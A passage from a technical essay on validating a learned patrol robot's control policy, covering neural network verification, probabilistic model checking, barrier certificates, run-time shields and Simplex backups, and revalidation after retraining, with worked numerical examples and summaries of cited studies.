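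The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs gives about a million pieces, and the patrol robot's camera has 307,200 pixels. Modern verifiers use tighter limits and split more efficiently, but Marzari and colleagues note that the worst-case computation still grows exponentially.

The choice of region matters as much as the effort put into the proof. The validator cares about all images of a junction with a guard in it, but nobody knows how to write that region as a set of pixel values. A region containing all images within a small pixel change of one photograph is easy to write down and covers camera noise. However, a proof for that region does not cover the same guard in a darker coat.

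A developer may also want a map of the inputs that lead to a forbidden action. Marzari and colleagues report how long this takes on small networks. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method found the whole unsafe region in 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters. Three approximate methods found about 90% of it in 0.3 to 12.8 seconds, but found less on most of the other tasks:

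| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

A map that covers 90% of the unsafe region is useful for choosing new training data, but it can't be used to prove that an input outside it is safe, because the other 10% of the region is also outside it.

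### When the policy draws its action

Proofs about which action scores highest suit a policy that always takes that action. But the patrol robot's softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so the robot will sometimes turn back even if "wait" scores higher for every input in the region.

The proof therefore has to limit a probability. Suppose a verifier shows that the score of "turn back" is at least m below the highest score throughout the region. Softmax probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, so the probability of turning back is at most

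1 / (1 + e^m).

| Proven gap m | Limit on the probability of turning back | Limit on the chance of doing so in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.67% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 36% |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 0.3% |

The first row is the ordinary proof that "turn back" never scores highest, and it is nearly worthless here.

The limit also depends on the temperature, a setting outside the network. Many systems divide the scores by the temperature before applying the softmax, and a higher temperature makes the choice more random. Raising it from 1 to 2 halves a proven gap of 10, which raises the limit on the probability of turning back from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 150. A developer who changes the temperature after the proof has to recalculate the limit.

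*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) measures how much of a model's behaviour goes unchecked when only its most likely choices are tested. It examines a small GPT-2 network that plans manufacturing steps one at a time. One version got every test case right when it always took the most likely step, yet it gave over 9% of its probability to other plans. The method follows every step with a probability of at least 0.5% and adds up the probability of the branches it cuts off. If the explored branches contain a violation with probability 0.1% and the cut-off branches total 2%, the true probability of a violation lies between 0.1% and 2.1%. Each interval covers only one input. The planner has only 7,840 possible inputs, so checking them all would be feasible, but a robot that takes camera images as input has far too many to check.

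Alternatively, the robot can delete forbidden actions after scoring, as the support requirement specifies. If a rule deletes "turn back" whenever a forklift is behind, the probabilities of the other three actions rise to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. Instead of analysing the network to prove the ban, the validator has to prove that the rule deletes the right actions, always leaves at least one, and can't be bypassed, which is the run-time limiter's job. If the rear sensor misses the forklift, the rule doesn't delete "turn back" and the robot still chooses it 5% of the time.

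### From one decision to a whole crossing

Proofs about single decisions don't add up to a safe crossing by themselves, because some risk remains in every permitted action and accumulates. Suppose, in a cut-down version of the junction, the patrol robot has only two actions and draws one of them at every step until it is across or touches somebody:

| Action | Probability of choosing it | Contact in that step | Safely across in that step |
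|---|---|---|---|
| pass left | 0.80 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |
| pass right | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

The average probability of contact in one step is 0.80 × 0.0005 + 0.20 × 0.003 = 0.001. Let x be the probability that the crossing eventually ends in contact. Contact happens in the first step with probability 0.001, and with probability 1 − 0.101 nothing is decided and the robot faces the same situation again, so

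x = 0.001 + (1 − 0.101)x,

which gives x = 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1.0%. Over a round of 20 such crossings, the chance of at least one contact is about 18%. These invented risks are far too high for a real site, but they keep the arithmetic visible.

Probabilistic model checking does the same calculation for systems with many states. The validator describes each state, the actions available in it and the probability of every outcome, and a program solves one equation per state. The result covers every possible sequence of events in the model, so it has no sampling error. The validator states the requirement in a logic that can express conditions such as "with probability at least 0.99, no contact until the robot is across", which the junction narrowly meets at 99.01%.

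### A limit that survives a change in the mix

The 1.0% figure depends on the robot passing left 80% of the time. If retraining changes that to 50%, the figure rises to 1.7% and the old proof no longer applies.

A model checker can also find the highest probability of contact that any series of permitted choices could produce. Here that probability is 0.003 / 0.103, or about 2.9%, which occurs when the robot passes right at every step. This limit holds for every mix of the two actions, including one that changes from step to step or depends on everything the robot has seen. The calculation doesn't use the network, so a validator can do it before the developer has trained one, and the limit stays valid after retraining.

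The limit depends on the permitted actions and on the environment model. If the operator also permits a manoeuvre with a contact probability of 0.01 per step and the same chance of getting across, the limit rises to 9.1%. If heavier traffic instead doubles the risk of contact when passing right, it rises to 5.7%.

Permitting the robot to wait can make the limit useless. If each step of waiting carries a contact probability of only 0.0002, the worst series of choices is to wait forever, which makes contact certain, so the model checker reports a limit of 100%. A real policy that waits 15% of the time would not wait forever, but the limit has to cover every permitted behaviour. If the requirement allows at most 60 steps of waiting per crossing, the limit drops to about 4.1%.

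The validator can also make an assumption between the exact mix and the worst case, which is that the policy stays within the mix requirement's tolerance of 0.05. If the robot passes right between 15% and 25% of the time, the probability of contact is between 0.87% and 1.11%. This upper bound is much tighter than the worst-case 2.9%, but someone must show that the policy stays within the tolerance in every state of the model, which again means analysing the network.

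### What existing tools can handle

COOL-MC connects a neural policy to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. It starts at the initial state, runs the policy in each state it reaches, and adds to the model only the states that the chosen action can lead to. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) used it to check small networks whose weights a language model had written. The largest model had 16,496 states, and the largest networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

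The share of correct decisions can be a poor guide to whether a policy meets its requirements. One network had to drive a simulated taxi through two jobs without carrying a passenger on low fuel. It chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met this requirement with probability 0. Two other networks chose well in only 39% of the states but were certain to complete their two jobs, because they made mistakes only in states that they never reached or that didn't affect the result. A proof covers only the property it states. Of six networks that completed two jobs with certainty, two never completed a third.

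Gross checked policies that always take the same action in the same state, so the only randomness came from the environment. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) also checked policies of this kind in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. Their method groups states by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether two quantities add up to less than a limit, and calculates the risk for the groups instead of for individual states. Grouping never understates the risk, so if the groups are safe, the policy is too. If the groups look unsafe, the method checks whether the real policy could produce that failure. If it couldn't, the method adds conditions to separate the states it had wrongly grouped and tries again.

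The tests covered 32 combinations of planning puzzle and policy, with a limit of 12 hours each. The policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The method finished on 16 combinations, and in ten of those it showed that the policy reached an unsafe state with a probability of at least 95% in the worst case. Informative bounds on better policies could take much longer. For one policy with 64 neurons per layer, narrowing the risk to between 17% and 19% took about two hours, and in some unfinished cases the range was still 10% to 100%. Only one general-purpose model checker solved any cases, and it solved just one.

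Bacci and Parker have come closest to the patrol robot's problem. According to Spieker and colleagues, their MOSAIC method turns a neural controller and its surroundings into a finite model, with probabilities given either exactly or as ranges, and checks it with the model checker PRISM. Vinzent and colleagues report that Bacci and Parker's 2022 work handles policies that choose their actions at random, over a limited number of steps and in an environment that responds predictably. The patrol robot chooses its actions at random, but the people and vehicles around it don't respond predictably.

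It is hard to say which method would work best for such a robot. Marzari and colleagues find no standard benchmarks for proofs about a policy and its environment together, and their timings cover only single decisions. They attribute the lack of benchmarks to the difficulty of modelling movement, uncertainty and requirements over time. Until such benchmarks exist, a validator has to try the candidate tools on a small model of the site.

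### Policies with memory, and transformers

If the patrol robot keeps a memory of earlier images, its action depends on that memory as well as on the current image, so a proof has to cover every memory that could arise. A verifier that gives each number in the memory its own range will include combinations that no real patrol could produce, so it may report failures that can't happen.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026) present RNN-ProVe in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The method estimates a violation rate instead of proving a worst case. It records the memories that occur in training and uses them to train a classifier that recognises plausible ones. It then generates random memories, discards the implausible ones and counts how often the rest lead to a forbidden action.

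Discarding implausible memories changes the estimate substantially. For a navigation policy on an 8 by 8 grid, RNN-ProVe estimated that 13.4% of plausible memories led to a violation, close to the 13.0% from an exhaustive calculation that used the same classifier. Sampling random memories without the filter gave 21.2%. RNN-ProVe took about 0.02 seconds, and the exhaustive calculation took 1,051 seconds. On a 16 by 16 grid, the exhaustive calculation had not finished after 45 minutes.

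On that larger grid, RNN-ProVe's estimate was 0.79%, with a stated margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to over 3%. The method is poorly suited to rare failures. By its sampling formula, a margin of error of one in 100,000 would require sampling about 26 billion plausible memories at 99% confidence. The percentage is also a share of plausible memories, each counted equally, rather than of encounters. If the patrol robot's dangerous memories arise only after a double turn back, they may make up a large share of its plausible memories even if they occur on very few nights.

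Transformers, the networks behind vision-language-action models, are even harder to verify. Many verifiers rely on the network being made of straight-line pieces, such as the max(x, 0) in the toy example. Marzari and colleagues note that a transformer's attention mechanism and its internal softmax don't have that form. A transformer also reads a history of varying length, which is hard to represent with existing methods. A validator whose robot runs such a model should expect to prove properties of the actions the policy is permitted to take, and to test the policy itself.

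### Certificates instead of a list of states

A model checker needs a finite list of states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Dividing them into cells gives a list, though a long one: 100 cells for each of six quantities makes a trillion combinations. A certificate can avoid this. It is a function V that gives every state a number, and for a safety limit it has to meet three conditions:

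- V is never negative,
- V is at least 1 in every state where contact has occurred,
- from any other state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value.

Mathematicians call a quantity that meets the third condition a supermartingale. The probability of ever reaching contact is then at most the starting value of V, because the average of V over all possible runs can't rise above that value, and V is at least 1 at the end of every run that ends in contact.

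The cut-down junction has a simple certificate. Let V be 1 after contact, 0 once the robot is across, and 0.003 / 0.103 = 0.0291 while the robot is crossing. If the robot passes right, the average next value is 0.003 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.897 × 0.0291 = 0.0291. If it passes left, the average is 0.0005 + 0.8995 × 0.0291 = 0.0267. Neither average exceeds 0.0291, so no mixture of the two does, which proves the worst-case limit of 2.9% for every mix.

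Checking that certificate took two lines, but finding one for a real robot is difficult. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) outlines an approach in which a neural network serves as V. The developer trains the network on sampled states, and a solver then searches for any state, sampled or not, that breaks one of the conditions. If the solver finds one, the developer adds it to the samples and continues training. If the solver shows that none exists, the proof is complete. The solver needs a full mathematical model of the system, although the training needs only samples.

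Other requirements need different conditions. For example, we can prove that the robot eventually gets across by finding a non-negative function whose value falls, on average, by at least some fixed amount per step until the robot is across. No such function exists for a policy that might wait forever.

*Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, 2026) describes existing certificate methods as either scaling poorly with the size of the system or giving loose limits. One common relaxation lets V rise by a small amount c per step on average, which makes a certificate easier to find. Over T steps the limit becomes the starting value plus c × T, so it gets weaker the longer the mission lasts. Mathiesen tested one family of certificates on quadcopters with six and eight state variables. That many variables can describe how a machine moves, but a camera image has hundreds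 of thousands of values, so the proof needs a simpler model of the camera's errors.

### If the environment model is wrong

These proofs rely on an environment model that nobody has proved. The 2.9% follows mathematically from contact probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.003 for the two actions, but the probabilities at the real junction may differ. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, while real systems face model errors, disturbances and change.

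One reply is that the validator can measure the assumptions. Suppose the 0.003 comes from 30 contacts in 10,000 steps of passing right beside a soft dummy. The exact 95% upper bound on the contact rate is then about 0.0041, which raises the worst-case limit from 2.9% to 3.9%. The validator must also measure the chance of getting across and allow for the uncertainty in the same way. These measurements describe the site and the manoeuvres, so they can remain useful when the mix changes, whereas a count of successful crossings describes only the policy that made them. This is the best argument for proof over further testing, but it is weaker if retraining also changes the vision network, because the contact rates depend partly on which people the robot fails to detect.

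In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) turn this reply into a procedure. They assume that the robot's controller and movement are known, and treat its vision as a source of random errors. They divide the state space into tiles, record many vision estimates in each tile, and compute a range for the probability of each error. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success consistent with those ranges. When the robot moves to a new environment, they collect new data and estimate how likely the new error probabilities are to fall within the old ranges.

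In their first experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a point without hitting a wall, using noisy estimates of where the point was. The model had 576 tiles, with 200 estimates in each. From the far corner, the proven probability of success was at least 69%. They then added a constant error to the estimates to imitate a changed environment:

| Environment | Actual success rate | Estimated fit to the old model |
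|---|---|---|
| unchanged (four data sets) | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| estimates off by 2.45 to 3 units (ten data sets) | 2.5% to 50.5% | 0% |

For this comparison, the old model gave a guaranteed success rate of at least 58%. That guarantee was false in all ten changed environments, and the measured fit revealed this every time. However, the changes were drastic. Peper and colleagues left out errors smaller than 2.45 units because they couldn't classify them conclusively, and slow, moderate drift is probably more common on a real site.

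The fit in the table is the median over the tiles, so up to half of them may fit worse. The 95% confidence in the original ranges accounts for the number of possible estimates within a tile but not for the number of tiles, so it applies to each tile separately and not to all 576 together. The proven limit can also depend heavily on tile size. In a small side experiment, halving the tile width from one unit raised the limit from 3.6% to 99.98%. In the second experiment, a car with a vision-based position estimate had to climb a hill. The method proved a success rate of at least 99.9%, but from starting points where the car was already close to the top and moving at or near full speed.

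Measurement also can't correct an unstated assumption. The simplified junction model treats every step alike, so it leaves out the danger of switching sides in front of a van. Suppose each change of side carries a contact probability of 0.01. The intended mix of 80% left and 20% right then ends in contact in about 3.3% of crossings, which is above the model's worst case of 2.9%. The true worst case is about 8.5%. A tester who measured passing left and passing right in separate trials would get both numbers right but miss the problem. Running complete crossings would reveal it, because the robot would make about 33 contacts in 1,000 crossings beside a dummy, while the original model predicts about 10.

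## Limiting the robot's actions while it runs

A proof about permitted actions applies only if the robot takes no other actions, but a policy that ends in a softmax will sometimes take a forbidden one. A run-time limiter, a separate component that checks each action before it reaches the motors, can prevent this by blocking or replacing any action that the requirement forbids. Engineers also call it a shield, a safety filter or run-time assurance.

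### Why a small component is easier to validate

The patrol robot's policy acts on histories of camera images, which are too numerous to list. At a junction, a limiter could work from four facts: whether the left side is blocked, whether the right side is blocked, whether something is close behind, and which side, if any, the robot has started to pass on. These give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 situations. With four possible actions in each, there are 96 cases. This limiter makes no random choices, so a tester needs to run each case only once and compare the result with the requirement.

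The limiter is small because it only has to reject unacceptable actions, while the policy has to find good ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) point out that the effort of building a limiter depends on the safety rule and a very coarse model of the surroundings, not on how the learning algorithm works.

The 96 cases test only the rule. If a sensor reports that the left side is clear when a lorry is parked there, the limiter correctly applies the rule for the wrong situation. The sensors and brakes therefore need separate evidence that they work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats a limiter as an addition to testing and proof. The limiter lets the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety evidence still hold, but it does not make the controller verifiable.

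### Switching to a backup

The Simplex architecture pairs the learned policy with a simple backup controller. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes how it works. Both controllers receive the sensor data and compute a command. A decision module then sends on the policy's command if the system is within its safety limits, and the backup's command otherwise. The backup performs less well, but it is simple enough to test exhaustively.

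The patrol robot's backup could simply brake. Suppose the robot drives at 3 metres per second, and its brakes take half a second to act, then slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It travels 1.5 metres before the brakes act and 4.5 metres while braking, or 6 metres in total. For the robot to stop 1 metre from a person standing still, the decision module must switch to the backup when the person is 7 metres away. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, they cover 5.25 metres in the 3.5 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the module must switch at 12.25 metres. The design therefore requires the robot's stopping distance, the positions of people and a limit on their speed, but no knowledge of the policy.

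The best-known limiter of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed with Lockheed Martin to protect fighter pilots. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it takes over and performs a set manoeuvre, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as a roll followed by a pull upwards. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. The system overrides a person instead of a learned policy, but the check is the same. However, the ground doesn't move, and AFRL says the system relies on GPS and a digital map of the terrain, whereas no such map exists for people walking around an industrial site.

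Standard Simplex requires a backup that engineers have verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification. In designs of this type, the computer predicts where the backup would take the system and keeps the latest path it found to be safe, so the system can always fall back on that path. Even a neural network can then serve as the backup, but the predictions have to be right.

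### Removing forbidden actions before the draw

Shielding suits a policy that picks from a list of actions. Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield from a safety rule and a coarse, finite-state model of the surroundings. They combine the two into a game in which the surroundings determine what happens next and the system chooses its action. A program finds every state from which the system can stay safe whatever the surroundings do. The shield then permits only actions certain to lead to such states.

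The example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 litres with nothing flowing out. Checking only one second ahead would allow the valve to open when the tank is already too full to rule out an overflow.

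The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe action after it chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, provided the surroundings behave as modelled. The proof no longer applies if, for example, a forklift moves faster than the model allows.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) describe a method called justified speculative control. One monitor tests whether the last movement fits the model used in the safety proof. If it does, a second monitor removes every action that the proof doesn't cover, and the learner chooses from the rest. If the movement doesn't fit, the learner may choose any action. The method assumes that the learner can observe the full state.

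They tried it on a simulated car that follows another in a straight line and can brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable:

| Result | With the monitors | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 10,492 |
| Falls too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Follows steadily | 473 | 72 |

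The monitors prevented every crash, but the car lost the vehicle it was following from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that their method led to fewer of these losses, but their table shows more than five times as many. They then added errors that the model didn't include, giving the car's relative position a 5% chance of shifting by 2 units. With these errors, between 3 and 7 starting states led to a crash, depending on the length of training. Letting the learner try any action after the model fails is reasonable in a simulation, but the patrol robot should stop and call a person.

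### What blocking does to the mix

Suppose pallets block both sides of a junction, so the patrol robot can only wait or turn back. Its policy gives these two actions probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05. If the limiter deletes the other two and rescales, waiting rises to 0.15 / 0.20 = 75% and turning back to 25%. If it instead replaces every forbidden draw with "wait", waiting rises to 95%:

| Action | Policy alone | Delete and rescale | Replace with "wait" |
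|---|---|---|---|
| pass left | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| pass right | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| wait | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| turn back | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 1.65 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.29 bits |

A limiter can therefore make a robot predictable even when it blocks every unsafe action. An intruder who put the pallets there could guess the robot's next move correctly 75% of the time with rescaling and 95% of the time with replacement. If a forklift is also close behind, the limiter permits only waiting, and the intruder can be certain of the next move.

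Redrawing until the robot gets a permitted action gives the same 75% and 25% as rescaling, as long as each draw uses a fresh random number. Here it takes five draws on average, and in about 1.2% of cases the first 20 draws are all forbidden, so the robot needs a rule for when to give up. If the software reuses the same seed for each attempt, it will keep drawing the same forbidden action. Rescaling avoids both problems, but a policy that generates movements from noise has no list of probabilities to rescale, so redrawing may be the only way to preserve the relative probabilities of its permitted movements.

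Alshiekh and colleagues' basic version replaces each unsafe action with an "arbitrary but fixed" safe one, which makes the robot predictable, as the last column shows. They also let the policy rank the actions, and the shield then takes the first safe one. If the ranking starts with the drawn action and lists the others from most to least probable, the robot again waits 95% of the time. If the policy draws the whole ranking at random, one action after another without repeats, the robot waits 75% of the time and takes the other safe action 25%.

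Rescaling also has a drawback, since it makes turning back, the action with the least training data, five times as likely. At two blocked junctions in a row, the robot turns back twice in 1 of 16 cases, compared with 1 in 400 at open junctions. Replacing blocked actions with "wait" avoids this but can leave the robot stuck. If the robot draws an action once per second, it will still be waiting after 60 seconds in about 4.6% of cases, missing the deadline for leaving a junction. With rescaling, this happens about once in 30 million cases. The operator has to decide which problem matters more, and the tester should log both the action the policy drew and the action the robot took.

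### Changing a command as little as possible

Some policies output a speed and a steering command instead of choosing from a list. A control barrier function can limit these continuous commands. It is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. At every moment, the limiter requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it. If the policy's command meets this condition, the limiter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it computes the nearest command that does.

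For a patrol robot driving straight towards a stationary person, let h be the distance d minus 1 metre. With α = 1/3 per second, the robot's speed may be at most (d − 1)/3, which is 3 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres, 2 at 7 metres, 1 at 4 metres and 0 at 1 metre. If the policy commands 3 metres per second at 7 metres, the limiter reduces it to 2. With α = 1/2, the robot could still drive at 3 metres per second at 7 metres, but it would have to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, which is more than its brakes can deliver. The designer therefore needs a model of how commands move the robot, the limits of its motors and brakes, and the position and speed of each obstacle.

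This design also makes the robot's random choices less varied. Suppose the policy draws a speed uniformly at random between 1 and 3 metres per second. At 7 metres from the person, the limiter reduces every draw above 2 to exactly 2, so half of all draws produce the same command.

In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) combine a barrier function with a search for the policy's weaknesses. During training, they collected the situations in which the policy acted unsafely. After training, they used a sampling-based method to map unsafe regions around each situation. The limiter keeps the robot away from these regions and from any obstacle its sensors detect. It makes the smallest correction to speed and turning rate that meets the barrier function's condition. The minimum distance is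 based on the precision of the sensors.

In tests on a real TurtleBot3, averaged over ten trajectories, the collision rate fell from 24.9% to 0% and the success rate rose from 72.7% to 100%. Ten collision-free runs alone support only the claim that the collision rate is below about 26%, so the stronger evidence is the 100 simulated trajectories per evaluation, which were also free of collisions. A validator should also check the formulas, because the paper's motion model for the TurtleBot3 implies that turning on the spot doesn't change the robot's distance to an obstacle, but the limiter's condition treats turning as if it did.

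A barrier function that respects a machine's physical limits is often hard to find. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, get around this by predicting what would happen if a backup manoeuvre started immediately. They use the smallest safety margin along that predicted path, including its end state, as h, and send the aircraft the command

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

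The weight λ is close to 0 when h is large and rises to 1 as h falls to zero, so control passes gradually to the backup.

Researchers tested the limiter on a modified F-16 in September 2024, over five flights with 14 test points. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn, and a human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, acceleration was limited to 4 g. The limiter's commands stayed within that limit, but the aircraft exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the simplified model didn't fully capture a slight delay in the aircraft's response.

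When a robot can steer left or right around an obstacle, blending can send it towards the obstacle instead. An equal mix of left and right would send the patrol robot straight ahead until the backup took over fully. A backup that only brakes avoids this.

### Testing the limiter

A validator should test the limiter separately and then on the complete robot. At least six faults need tests:

| Fault | How to provoke it | What to measure |
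|---|---|---|
| Wrong state estimate | shift or delete obstacles in the limiter's input | largest error at which the robot still keeps its distance |
| Late intervention | delay messages, overload the computer | distance left once the robot has stopped |
| No permitted action left | block both sides with a forklift behind and a lorry reversing towards the robot | whether the robot takes the planned emergency action and raises an alarm |
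| Repeated switching | hold an obstacle at the switching distance | interventions per minute, time spent stuck |
| Unsafe backup | start it at many speeds, on wet ground, with traffic behind | violations of the requirement |
| Policy trained without the limiter | run whole tasks with the limiter on | completed tasks as well as collisions |

Tests should combine faults. Suppose the robot drives at 3 metres per second and should stop 1 metre from a person. A distance error of half a metre is harmless by itself, and so is an extra delay of a fifth of a second, during which the robot travels another 60 centimetres. With both faults, the robot goes 1.1 metres too far and hits the person.

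The assumptions behind the backup can fail too. If wet ground halves the braking force, the patrol robot needs 10.5 metres to stop instead of 6, so switching at 7 metres is too late. Braking can also be the wrong response, for example when a forklift is close behind.

Repeated switching usually happens because the limiter returns control to the policy at the same point where it took over. The policy accelerates, the backup brakes, and the robot jerks back and forth. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control only once the system is safe and stable again. The patrol robot could switch to the backup at 7 metres and back to the policy at 9. Testers should also count unnecessary interventions. Air Combat Command, for example, requires Auto GCAS to activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground.

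A safe limiter can still ruin the robot's work if it pushes the policy into situations missing from its training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this on a robot arm controlled by two vision-language-action models. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every run, and a barrier-function filter steered the arm around it. Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. With it, the arm never did, but success at the task often fell. The table gives success rates over 20 runs, whether or not the arm hit anything:

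| Model and task | No filter | Filter, ordinary training | Filter, varied paths in training | Filter, avoidance in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, close drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, close drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from more varied demonstrations, not more data. Better training did not remove the need for the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, the two retrained π0.5 policies avoided the obstacle in 80% and 65% of runs, and in only 50% and 35% when the obstacles were unfamiliar. The filter models only the gripper end of the arm, so a validator would have to test separately whether the elbow can hit something.

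A policy trained with the limiter on can come to depend on it. In one version that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the limiter replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and the learner credits the resulting reward to the unsafe action. Training then doesn't discourage unsafe actions, so the limiter must stay on afterward. The validator can't rely on such a policy to avoid unsafe actions if the limiter fails.

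### When the limiter depends on the same perception

If the patrol robot's camera misses a guard in a dark coat, a limiter that uses the same camera will miss the guard too. Several recent limiters have this weakness. Huang and colleagues' filter finds obstacles with a learned object detector and a depth camera. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) presents a filter for a wheeled robot. The filter uses only a colour camera and takes 9.2 milliseconds per check. Trained entirely in simulation, it improved success and collision-free rates in 180 real-world episodes, ten for each combination of policy, environment and filter setting.

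That result supports a partial reply to the objection. A limiter that shares the policy's camera can correct a bad response to an obstacle that the camera shows, but it can't correct for an obstacle that the camera misses. If the patrol robot starts to turn back in front of a forklift, which it has a 5% chance of doing, the limiter can correct it as long as a sensor detects the forklift.

A stronger solution is to give the limiter a different sensor from the policy's. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating a learned component gives little protection against faults the copies share, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces these faults. With a laser scanner, the patrol robot's limiter could detect something 5 metres ahead without having to recognise it as a person. This task is easier than the policy's and doesn't depend on the colour of the person's coat.

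Different sensors can still fail together. Suppose the camera and the scanner each miss one person in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same person about once in a million encounters. But if thick fog blinds both in one encounter in 10,000, they miss the same person about a hundred times as often. Extra distance in the limiter's rule covers measurement errors up to a known size, but it doesn't protect a person whom neither sensor detects.

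I think the objection is decisive against a limiter that shares the policy's camera, if the limiter is meant to catch people the policy fails to see. It is much weaker against a limiter with its own scanner, but the validator then has to measure how often both sensors fail together. If both sensors never missed the same dummy in 3,000 staged encounters in fog, rain and glare, that would support a joint miss rate below about 0.1% for those conditions. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take about three million such encounters, so that claim has to rest mainly on physical reasons why the two sensors should not fail at the same time.

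## Validating again after the robot has learned

When the patrol robot retrains, its limiter stays the same, so the tests of the limiter's 96 cases are still valid. Most of the other evidence describes a policy the robot no longer runs. How often a validator must replace that evidence depends on when the robot learns.

A frozen policy doesn't learn after its test, so the test results stay valid as long as the site and hardware stay the same. With periodic retraining, developers train a new version on recent logs, put it through a release test and install it if it passes. With online learning, the policy changes during the patrol, so by the time a tester has finished testing one version, the robot is running another. Developers can often avoid this by letting a copy of the policy learn from the robot's data while the tested version stays in control, which turns online learning into periodic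 retraining.

### What evidence survives an update

| Evidence | After the policy changes |
|---|---|
| Tests of the limiter's 96 cases | still valid if the limiter and its rules stay the same |
| Measured braking distance | still valid on the same hardware |
| Worst-case limit of 2.9% on contact in a crossing | still valid if the permitted actions and contact rates stay the same |
| Proof about the network's outputs in a region | lapses, but the verifier can run again |
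| Failure rate from 3,000 encounters | lapses |
| Neuron coverage | lapses, because the same neurons may now respond to different things |
| Estimated share of unseen encounters | lapses if the new policy gets into different situations |

The evidence in the top three rows remains valid after an update because it doesn't depend on the weights of the network that chooses the action. However, if retraining changes the vision network, the tester has to measure the contact rates again. The tester can also reuse the list of test scenarios but has to rerun them.

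### Estimating a new policy from old logs

The old policy's failure rate doesn't apply to the new one, but off-policy evaluation can use the old policy's logs to estimate how the new one would perform. This works for the patrol robot because the old policy chose at random, so the logs record what happened after each action and how probable that action was. If the robot had always passed left, its logs would contain no data about passing right.

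Each logged result gets a weight, which is the probability that the new policy gives to the logged action divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. This is importance sampling again, applied to actions instead of scenarios. For n logged decisions, where rᵢ is the result of decision i, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ rᵢ × π_new(aᵢ | hᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | hᵢ).

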